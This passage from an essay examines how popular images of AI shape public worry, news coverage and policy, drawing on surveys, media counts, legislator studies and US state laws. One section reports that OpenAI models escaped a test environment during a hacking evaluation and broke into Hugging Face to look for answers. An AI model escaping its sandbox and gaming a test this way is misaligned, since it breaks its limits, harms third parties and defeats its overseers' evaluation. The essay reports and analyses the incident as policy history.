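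Hollywood makes such comparisons harder because people in many countries see the same films. Vicsek and Pinter's students mentioned no Hungarian science fiction, only films and series from abroad. According to research they cite, Western stories about AI have influenced audiences around the world, and local traditions stand out mainly in certain Asian countries. A Japanese adult may well have grown up with both Astro Boy and the Terminator. Newspapers in different countries also report different AI dangers, so a difference in what two populations fear could come from the news.

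### Income, trust and experience of use

National income explains little of Pew's ranking. The two least concerned countries are South Korea, which is rich, and India, which is poor, while Brazilians (48%) are about as worried as the much richer Americans. Awareness of AI explains a little more. Digital Watch's *Most people more worried than excited about AI* reports that people in wealthier countries have heard more about AI, and that awareness is low in India and Kenya. Many Indians may be unconcerned because they know little about AI, but that can't explain low concern in Japan, where awareness is high.

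Trust in government is a more promising explanation. Many adults in India and Israel trust their own country to regulate AI, and both countries rank near the bottom for concern. Someone who expects the government to control AI has less reason to worry, whatever films they have seen. Low concern could also lead to trust, since people who think AI is harmless may find it easy to trust whoever regulates it.

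Within a country, experience seems to reassure people. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that people who use the internet less often are particularly likely to be more concerned than excited, as are older adults, women and people with less education. But Americans use AI a lot and are still at the top of the list for concern. In the ten-country study of how human an AI seemed, people gave similar ratings whether they had used AI a lot or a little, so exposure doesn't explain the differences between those countries either.

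*Conditional Values* found that, across most of the countries it covers, a general belief in the benefits of science and technology predicted attitudes to AI more consistently than any other answer in the survey, though more strongly in some places than in others. An apparent national attitude to robots may therefore be largely an attitude to technology in general. That weakens explanations based on particular films, but it is compatible with the progress imaginary, which applies much the same belief to AI.

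The survey that comes closest to comparing particular dangers is again about weapons. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 9,000 people in China, Taiwan, the United States and six European countries. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from advice on non-lethal decisions to weapons that kill without human control. Such weapons had the least support in all nine countries. If national stories determined which dangers people noticed, people in China, where robots are supposedly seen as colleagues, might have objected most to something else. The agreement could reflect Hollywood's influence in all nine countries, but even without films, people can think of good reasons to object to a machine deciding whom to kill.

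Jungherr and colleagues found that moral objection to lethal machines was linked mainly to people's views of fully autonomous weapons, and much less to their views of other military AI. People who thought AI was generally beneficial were more supportive of its military uses, and so, to a lesser extent, were people with hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw AI as risky were also more supportive, perhaps because they thought their country couldn't do without it. The researchers had expected them to be less supportive. In Europe, support was higher among people who distrusted Russia.

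## Does news of one AI danger displace news of others?

Crawford and Calo complained in 2016 that hypothetical scenarios had come to dominate public debate about AI, but they gave no count of articles. Researchers have since done many counts and found that catastrophe made up a small part of what newspapers reported about AI's dangers up to late 2024. It is harder to establish whether catastrophe displaced other coverage, because nobody can know what editors would have printed instead.

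### What newspapers reported

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, started with links to 1.2 million English-language articles mentioning AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They kept the articles from national news outlets whose political leaning an independent website had rated, then lost about three-quarters of those to paywalls and dead links. That left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify the articles that described harms of AI, which numbered 16,312, and to sort the harms into categories that two of the researchers had developed by hand from a sample.

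| Category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Lost jobs, unstable markets, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Damage to mental health, over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
| Content safety | 8.3% | Sexual deepfakes, child abuse material, help with making weapons |
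| Existential | 7.2% | Human extinction, loss of control leading to war |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water, carbon emissions |

An article could count in several categories. Discrimination appeared in 13.0% of the articles, nearly twice the share for all existential risks combined, even though the period included the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement. Economic risks such as lost jobs appeared in about a quarter.

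The ranking of risks was similar across all six regions, with societal risks first and legal risks second in each. The share for existential risk ranged from 9.0% in Europe and the Middle East down to 6.7% in North America, and was lower still in Africa. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental risk less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

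These figures limit how much displacement could have occurred. Roughly 1,200 of the articles mentioned existential risk. If each had replaced an article about some other harm, those other harms would otherwise have had about 8% more articles. That estimate is generous, since some of the 1,200 also discussed other harms. But the figures are averages over almost three years, and Allaham and colleagues don't break them down by month. An average of 7% could mean 2% in most months and 30% in a few, and the critics tend to complain in those few months.

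The ranking doesn't track every danger separately. Allaham and colleagues left out six of the original twelve categories because GPT-4o was too unreliable at identifying them. One of the six was "structure and power", so the ranking can't show whether newspapers neglected the concentration of power. Dependence on chatbots falls under cognitive risks, along with lost creativity and distorted body images. The existential category also excludes some catastrophic risks. For example, a story about AI helping someone build a chemical weapon counts as content safety.

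The small percentages are less certain than they look. Allaham and colleagues sorted 1,060 harms themselves and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them in a plainly wrong category. Misplacing a few harms between a large category and a small one can noticeably change the small one's percentage. The count also gives a front-page story the same weight as a brief item on an inside page, though readers probably don't. The sample contains only free English-language articles and none from Latin America.

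### Lessons and vocabularies

Other researchers classify the news in ways that reveal less about particular dangers. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Andrew Piper and Edie Pearman (2026) used language models to infer the moral of each of 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East. They describe a "cautionary bias" in the North American articles. But an article about biased hiring software and one about extinction could both have the moral that people should be careful with AI, so this bias doesn't show which danger editors preferred.

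In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used software to find groups of words that appeared in similar contexts in 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and 1.4 million tweets from verified accounts. They then labelled the groups, rather than starting from a list of harms. The topics included bias, job replacement, misinformation, mental health and existential risk, but also robot vacuum cleaners, knee surgery and Tesla. Stories about extinction may therefore have displaced gadget reviews rather than reports of everyday harms.

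In the tweets, "terminator" belonged to a group with "robocop" and "film", while the existential risk group contained words such as "singularity" and "wipe_out". This is weak evidence that people who wrote about extinction were mostly not writing about the films. The groups are only sets of words, so they can't show whether an article treats something as a harm. An article that celebrates robots taking over dull work may use many of the same words as one about layoffs. The software also analyzed only the sentences around each mention of AI, an average of 84 words per article. The tweets end on 20 April 2023, more than a month before the extinction statement, so they can't show what happened to other topics afterwards.

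Worry about losing control of AI was in the news long before that statement. Anthis and colleagues cite an older analysis by Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz of 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, which found that concern about loss of control and hope for health care were both growing.

### After the warnings of 2023

The warnings of spring 2023 came close together, so they offer a rough test of displacement. If attention to existential risk takes attention and money from everyday harms, then attention to those harms and funding for work on them should have fallen afterwards. An analysis late that year checked for a fall in Google searches, in the Twitter followers of people who campaign on present harms, and in grants to their organisations. It also examined new policies and drew a comparison with environmentalism. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the existential-risk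 camp, but disclosed this and published the figures.

Searches about other AI concerns mostly rose after the warnings about extinction. Compared with the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, searches for "AI ethics" rose by 1.0 standard deviation, a unit based on how much interest in a topic normally varies. Searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by 0.5, while searches for autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. But interest in almost everything to do with AI was growing in 2023, so searches for algorithmic bias might have risen more without the talk of extinction.

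To deal with this, the analysis used a statistical model that held general interest in AI constant. In the model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with these changes:

| Search topic | Change (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | 0.20 to 0.59 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | 0.06 to 0.49 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to 0.39 |
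| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 |

Most of the other topics showed no clear change. The analysis treated copyright as the only possible case of distraction, but people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The interval for AI ethics is also entirely below zero, so that topic may have lost a little interest too. The model isn't good enough to settle either case. It assumes that nothing else pushed both kinds of search up or down together, which is unlikely. It also implies that interest in existential risk slightly *reduced* searches for Paul Christiano, who works on that risk.

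Campaigners on present harms gained Twitter followers faster during and after the warnings than before. Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump. All three were publicly disputing the warnings, so some of the new followers may have followed them for the argument about extinction. The campaigners still gained attention, but these followers didn't necessarily learn anything about present harms such as wage theft.

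The grants are easier to interpret. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the league $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. On 1 November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided to give some of this money before the warnings.

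The environmental comparison was inconclusive. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and its share of deaths fell in rich and middle-income countries over three decades in which climate change became a major public issue. That share might have fallen faster if climate change had received less attention.

The analysis found some reason to think that existential risk had not so far drawn attention or resources away from present harms. That seems fair, since a sudden collapse in support for work on everyday harms would have shown up, and none did. But the analysis covered only about eight months after the first warnings, and public interest in existential risk soon fell back, so it tested only the effect of a short burst of attention. Nobody seems to have extended its data series on searches, followers and grants through 2026.

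### From Hugging Face to "completely hijacked"

A much bigger burst came in the summer and autumn of 2026. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, said it had suffered an unusually automated cyberattack. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. During an internal test of hacking ability, they had escaped the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers. This was the escape that horrified Engagious's focus groups in August. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face told the police about the attack before it knew who was behind it, and that the immediate damage was limited. Anthropic and OpenAI made announcements of this kind about a week apart.

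The argument that followed was about open-source AI as well as rogue machines. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* on 28 July that dozens of companies led by Nvidia had formed an alliance to build open-source AI tools for defence against hackers. Many of them had just signed a letter urging the American government not to ban models that anyone can download. Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* that OpenAI was describing the incident as a "warning shot" in late August.

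On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story in Fortune, says his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reported two days later that the resignation was dominating headlines and cable news, and that other employees of AI companies had added their own warnings.

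Complaints soon followed from both left and right. On 14 September, Lennard (2026) argued in the left-wing *Intercept* that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI used in war while executives get rich. The article was titled *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*. A day later Bonilla (2026), who writes for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters, called AI danger the "consensus top story" of the three networks' evening newscasts in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, and accused the media of campaigning for regulation that would suit the AI industry. Because the two writers agree on so little else, their shared complaint is decent evidence that catastrophe was getting a great deal of coverage.

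On 28 September, six days after President Trump's speech at the United Nations, Sinha (2026) wrote in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" popular discourse and policy conversations about AI that month. Like Ball, Sinha objects to reports that call software "rogue", a word that makes it sound like a creature.

### What the September figures leave out

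All the figures from that month measure how much attention catastrophe received. Nobody seems to have published a count of stories about jobs, children, data centres and bias before, during and after September 2026, so the claim that stories about catastrophe displaced them is untested.

The word "completely" is too strong. Workers still mattered to the Americans AP-NORC polled in late September, after weeks of alarming news. But the poll measured concern, so it can't show whether newspapers had printed less about jobs.

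Some of the reporting on loss of control also dealt with other dangers. Booth quoted a New York legislator who blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for weakening a law that would have forced companies to disclose such incidents, which is a complaint about corporate power. He also interviewed Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, the group that wrote *Artificial Power*, about the industry's poor security. The coverage of extinction gave Lennard an occasion to write about data centres and war. A few articles can't show how coverage changed overall, but attention to Covid-19 seems to have spread to related problems in the same way.

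Sinha adds that safety concerns seem to have taken over like this at least once a year since the pause letter of 2023. If so, they must also recede each time. Repeated bursts are useful to researchers because a drop in stories about bias after each of four bursts would be hard to attribute to chance, unlike a drop in one September.

### The count that would test it

Researchers could choose a fixed set of newspapers, news agencies and evening newscasts, and count their stories each week from January 2025 to the end of 2026. For each story about AI, coders would record its length and prominence, every danger it discussed, and which danger was the main subject. The researchers would also need to sample the rest of the news, since the displaced stories may not have been about AI.

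Coders would also have to decide beforehand how to classify the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the break-in primarily as a security issue, and later as a result of models resorting to "misaligned strategies" on hard tasks. In Allaham and colleagues' scheme, a July article about the break-in might fall under system and operational risks, one of the categories they dropped, and a September article about the same event under existential risk. A researcher could then report a surge in coverage of existential risk that was partly due to classifying the same event differently.

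Coxon's resignation suits such a study better than the break-in does, because its timing had little to do with jobs, children, data centres or bias. But schools go back in September, which may produce stories about children and chatbots every year, and in September 2026 candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections, where data centres could come up as a local issue. Comparing September with August would mix the effects of the resignation, the school year and the elections. Comparing it with September 2025 would account for the school year, and comparing outlets that gave Coxon a lot of space with outlets that gave him little would help account for the elections. The study should compare changes in each outlet's coverage, since an outlet with several AI reporters will probably publish more about every danger.

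Suppose the earlier pattern predicts 220 stories a week about those four subjects in mid-September. If the outlets published 150, that would support Sinha, while 260 would suggest that the alarm had drawn reporters towards other dangers. If a week with 150 stories were followed by a later one with 290, editors would have postponed the missing stories, not dropped them. A late report on a biased hiring program is still useful to most readers, but it might not help an applicant the program rejected in the meantime.

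## Do policymakers attend to what the dominant image shows?

A newspaper report on a biased hiring program may protect future applicants if it prompts a legislator to act. Popular images could influence legislators less than other people, because staff, experts and lobbyists brief them, or more, because legislators vote on hundreds of subjects and may know little about most of them.

Two quantitative studies bear on this question. Both are by political scientists now at Purdue University, and both use data from before the release of ChatGPT, when few legislatures had dealt with AI.

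### Stories in legislators' inboxes

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023) reports an experiment by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails, chosen at random, inviting it to a webinar about AI. Some emails told a story, some offered expert information, and the control emails only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The researchers recorded who clicked on the links, registered for the webinar or attended it.

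In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Schiff and Schiff give two examples of the stories. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, a familiar part of the progress imaginary. The other was about an everyday harm, the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error.

Stories raised engagement by 34% over the control emails (the blog says 30%), and expert information raised it by 28%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These increases are relative, so if 6 offices in 100 responded to the control email, about 8 in 100 would respond to a story. Because the control email contained little about AI, the experiment mainly shows that legislators prefer reading about AI to reading about a think tank.

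The emails about ethics did as well as the emails about competition, among both Democrats and Republicans. If the progress imaginary kept legislators from noticing everyday harms, the ethics emails should have done worse. This is decent evidence against the strong version of the filtering claim, but clicking on a link is a very weak form of noticing, since a legislator could read about Robert Williams and still vote to buy more facial recognition cameras.

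Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws were more likely to respond to both the stories and the expert information, so they seem to have wanted to learn about AI in any form. Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups suggested that fiction matters most to people who have no other source of information, but this result doesn't show that the same is true of inexperienced legislators. None of the examples involved a hostile machine or a friendly chatbot, so the experiment can't show how legislators respond to the menace or companion imaginary.

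### Whether Congress follows the public

In the other study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) examined whether members of Congress take up the aspects of AI that the public is discussing. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and the 1,477 tweets about AI that members of Congress posted in those years. He used keyword lists to find the tweets that mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, and counted each kind by week.

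He then used a statistical model to test whether the public's tweets helped predict Congress's, after allowing for each week's number depending partly on earlier weeks. The table shows how much more Congress tweeted about a subject in weeks when the number of public tweets about it was one standard deviation higher.

| Subject | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets | Increase | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
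| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress only in discussions of AI in general or its economic side. A second model, which included *New York Times* articles and the effects of earlier weeks, showed a similar pattern. In that model, the public's tweets explained 9–10% of the variation in how much Congress tweeted about AI.

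The word "only" is too strong. Judging from the p-values, the true increase for innovation could be anywhere from about 4% to 36%, and the true change for ethics anywhere from a 5% fall to a 31% rise. These ranges overlap so much that the public could easily have as much influence on ethics as on innovation. The first model also compares tweets from the same week, so a product launch or a scandal could have prompted both groups to tweet. Schiff warns against reading the results as proof of cause. People who put #AI in their tweets are also an unrepresentative sample of the public, since many probably work in technology or sell it.

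At the start of 2017, almost none of the AI tweets from members of Congress mentioned ethics. By the end of 2019 about half did, more than mentioned innovation. Among the public, the share mentioning ethics rose only from 5–6% to about 8%, and people tweeting about AI were much more interested in innovation. The shift in Congress is hard to reconcile with the claim that stories of progress keep AI's ethical dangers out of sight, though a keyword count would also include a tweet praising a company for its ethical AI.

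Official plans changed less than the tweets. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) analysed 63 AI documents that the federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. Many named ethics as a concern, but few turned it into specific measures. Most of the events and statistics they cited were about economic growth or foreign rivals. Some ethical aims were also justified on economic grounds, such as making AI trustworthy so that more consumers would adopt it. Privacy got more attention than inequality, perhaps because officials could imagine a technical fix for privacy problems.

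This fits the weak version of the filtering effect, because the officials had noticed the ethical problems but gave them less weight than growth, or valued solving them as a means to growth. But this evidence doesn't show that an image was responsible. Schiff suggests that agencies interpreted the new concerns through their existing habits and powers, and a commerce department would probably think about commerce whatever picture of AI was popular.

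### Reagan, Biden and two films

Stories about presidents who watch films seem to offer more direct evidence. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager breaks into a military computer that nearly starts a nuclear war because it can't distinguish a game from a real war. *Dark Territory* (2016), a history of cyberwar by the journalist Fred Kaplan, describes the film's effect on President Reagan. Reagan saw it at Camp David in June 1983, and a few days later asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether something like that could really happen. The general looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

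The sequence makes it plausible that the film had some influence. But specialists had been warning about such break-ins since the 1960s, and in the summer of 1983 a group of young hackers from Milwaukee made the news for breaking into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. The film may have brought an existing worry to the president's attention sooner. The directive was meant to keep intruders out of computers and did not address the other half of the plot, whether a computer should control missiles.

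The story about President Biden is weaker. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order on AI. *Biden signing new AI order*, an Associated Press story (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), mentioned that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David one weekend with Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff. The film's villain is a rogue, sentient AI called "the Entity", which sinks a submarine and kills the crew in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about.

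Biden was already concerned about AI. He had discussed it with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, a month before the film came out, and the order followed months of meetings with advisers, scientists and executives.

The order's contents don't match the film very well either. It required leading AI developers to share their safety test results with the government, and told a federal agency to write safety standards. Those measures might help against an AI like the Entity. But the order also covered privacy, civil rights, consumer protection, scientific research and workers' rights, and asked for guidance on labelling AI-generated content. The labels are slightly connected to the film, where the Entity imitates a character's voice. Boak and O'Brien give a simpler explanation, that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had learned that software could clone a voice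 from a three-second recording.

Labour and civil rights groups had pressed the White House to deal with AI's existing harms, which helps explain why the order was so broad. The order included their concerns, which should have been missing if the image of AI as a menace had determined what the president noticed.

In *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, Drezner describes how other outlets inflated the anecdote. *The Times* of London said the film had "stoked Joe Biden's AI fears", and the AV Club wrote that Biden had apparently started taking AI seriously after watching it. None of the stories Drezner lists added any information about the order to the Associated Press's report. He suspects that the fake images impressed Biden more than the film did, and that the film impressed Reed more. Drezner has written a book about zombies and international relations,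 so he is not hostile to the idea that fiction affects policy.

Such anecdotes also reach the public selectively. Journalists are more likely to report that a president watched a film about a danger if the president then signed something related to it. Two cases can show that a film may prompt a question in the Oval Office, but not how often that happens or whether the policy would have been different without the film.

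### What American states have enacted

Laws are a better record of what policymakers acted on. Most US AI laws come from the states, because federal policy moved towards deregulation in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159 state AI laws in 2025 (Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, *State Technology Policy Report 2025*). MultiState, a company that tracks legislation for clients, counted 144 (*How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*). Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* gives the university's count for 2026 up to 1 July.

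The two trackers sort laws differently, and some laws may fit several categories, but their figures give a rough idea of the subjects:

| Subject | Laws | Period | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 67 of 144 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Duties on private companies | 28 of 144 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Safety of the most advanced models | 2 of 144 | 2025 | MultiState |
| Companion chatbots | 14 of 109 | January–June 2026 | New York University |
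| Health insurers' use of AI | At least 6 of 109 | January–June 2026 | New York University |

Almost half of the laws in MultiState's count dealt with deepfakes, which don't feature much in any of the three imaginaries. Lawmakers have other reasons to be interested in them, since deepfakes have identifiable victims, some of them politicians, and a law against making sexual images of people without their consent has few opponents. The chatbot laws mostly follow the ones that California and New York passed in 2025, after the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

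Discrimination is the everyday harm for which state legislation has failed or been weakened. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and cut it back severely in 2026. Dozens of comprehensive bills on the subject came before state legislatures in 2025, and all failed. Texas passed a general AI law, but legislators first removed many of its duties on private companies, according to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*.

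States passed two laws about catastrophe in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, when they passed at least 20 on chatbots and health insurers. That counts against blaming the retreat on talk of catastrophe, as a supporter of the distraction hypothesis might. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's opposition to diversity programmes explains at least part of the retreat. In December 2025 the president also signed an order that threatened to challenge state AI laws in court, but it listed child safety and data centres among the subjects that states should remain free to regulate. States then passed many laws on both. Brennen suspects the order had some influence, though he thinks both subjects would have attracted attention anyway.

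Advocates can also choose how to present a bill. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed early AI laws. They found that advocates used "subsystem shopping", attaching AI to whichever existing policy area offered the best chance of success. Someone worried about biased software might get further by calling it an insurance problem than a racial justice problem. This supports the sceptics' view that people often pick a picture to suit their goal, though they would have little reason to do so if pictures had no effect.

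A count of AI laws is only a rough guide to which dangers legislators take seriously, because some of the laws aren't about dangers. Montana's Right to Compute Act, for example, protects people's right to own and use computing resources. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) lists "innovation safeguards" among the most common types of AI law in 2025, alongside laws on health care and chatbots. A count also gives every law equal weight, but one law that binds the largest AI companies may matter more than a dozen that each extend an existing criminal offence to cover a new kind of fake image.

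### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California has twice tried to make such a law. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them if a model caused mass casualties or comparable harm. Large technology companies and investors lobbied against the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. In the month before the veto, he signed more than a dozen other AI bills, several of them on deepfakes.

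The legislators had clearly noticed the risk of catastrophe and given it enough weight to pass a bill. But that bill did not become law, while bills on everyday harms did. Critics of doom stories would expect the opposite, though this result covers only that month and the state where many of the leading AI companies are based.

Newsom then commissioned an expert report, which warned in June 2025 of "irreversible harms" and recommended more transparency. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed a milder successor, SB 53. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the first American state law aimed at developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they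 must also report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law relies mainly on disclosure and leaves out the shutdown requirement and most of the liability that companies had fought in SB 1047.

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which requires developers to explain how they test for catastrophic risks from misuse or loss of control. Illinois added a requirement for yearly outside audits. By October 2026 all three states had such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

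Loss of control has therefore entered the law in a form that has little to do with the Terminator. New York's RAISE Act doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, and the duties it creates are mostly paperwork. Politics again explains some of the timing. Brennen and colleagues think the Trump administration's attempt to stop states from regulating AI prompted several Democratic states to regulate it more strongly, and they give the RAISE Act as an example.

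These laws don't seem to have crowded out action on everyday harms in California. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243 on companion chatbots, along with one bill extending the state's law on sexual deepfakes and another on labelling AI-generated content. He might have signed stronger versions without SB 53, but the timing gives no evidence of that.

### What leaders say and what they pay for

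Speeches give a different impression from state laws. In February 2024 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament, warned that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers, including cyberattacks, terrorism and disinformation. Crawford and Calo made a similar complaint, but the committee was less worried about people whom software had treated unfairly than about Britain missing the economic benefits of language models and coming to depend on foreign companies. Its criticism of the menace imaginary was therefore based partly on the progress imaginary.

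Less than three years later, the British government was more worried about losing control of AI. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon start to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked countries to create a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

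Two leaders don't represent all governments, as President Trump's speech in September shows. The change in Britain also has a more obvious explanation than an image of AI. AI had become far more capable since 2024, and an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems that summer. Those developments could have led a cautious minister to the same conclusion without any influence from science fiction.

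Governments have spent public money on AI largely to expand it. Stanford HAI estimates that the American government committed about $20.4 billion to AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Britain committed $1.6 billion over the same period, more than a quarter of it in 2024. In Europe and Central Asia, the number of AI supercomputers with state backing rose from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. These totals don't show how much went to preventing any particular danger, and supercomputers can be used to test models for safety as well as to train them. The spending fits the progress imaginary, but the totals can't show that the imaginary caused it, and such spending is part of what makes it an imaginary.

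Governments also hear a lot from the companies that would benefit. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI at US congressional hearings in 2025, up from 5 in 2017. Of the 2025 witnesses, 37% came from industry, more than from any other group, and 15% came from academia. Industry's share was much higher in the six Senate hearings that Leach studied, so those hearings may exaggerate how much companies dominate in Congress as a whole.

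Burnham has not yet turned his warning into a law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* reported in December that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, risk disclosure and independent checks.
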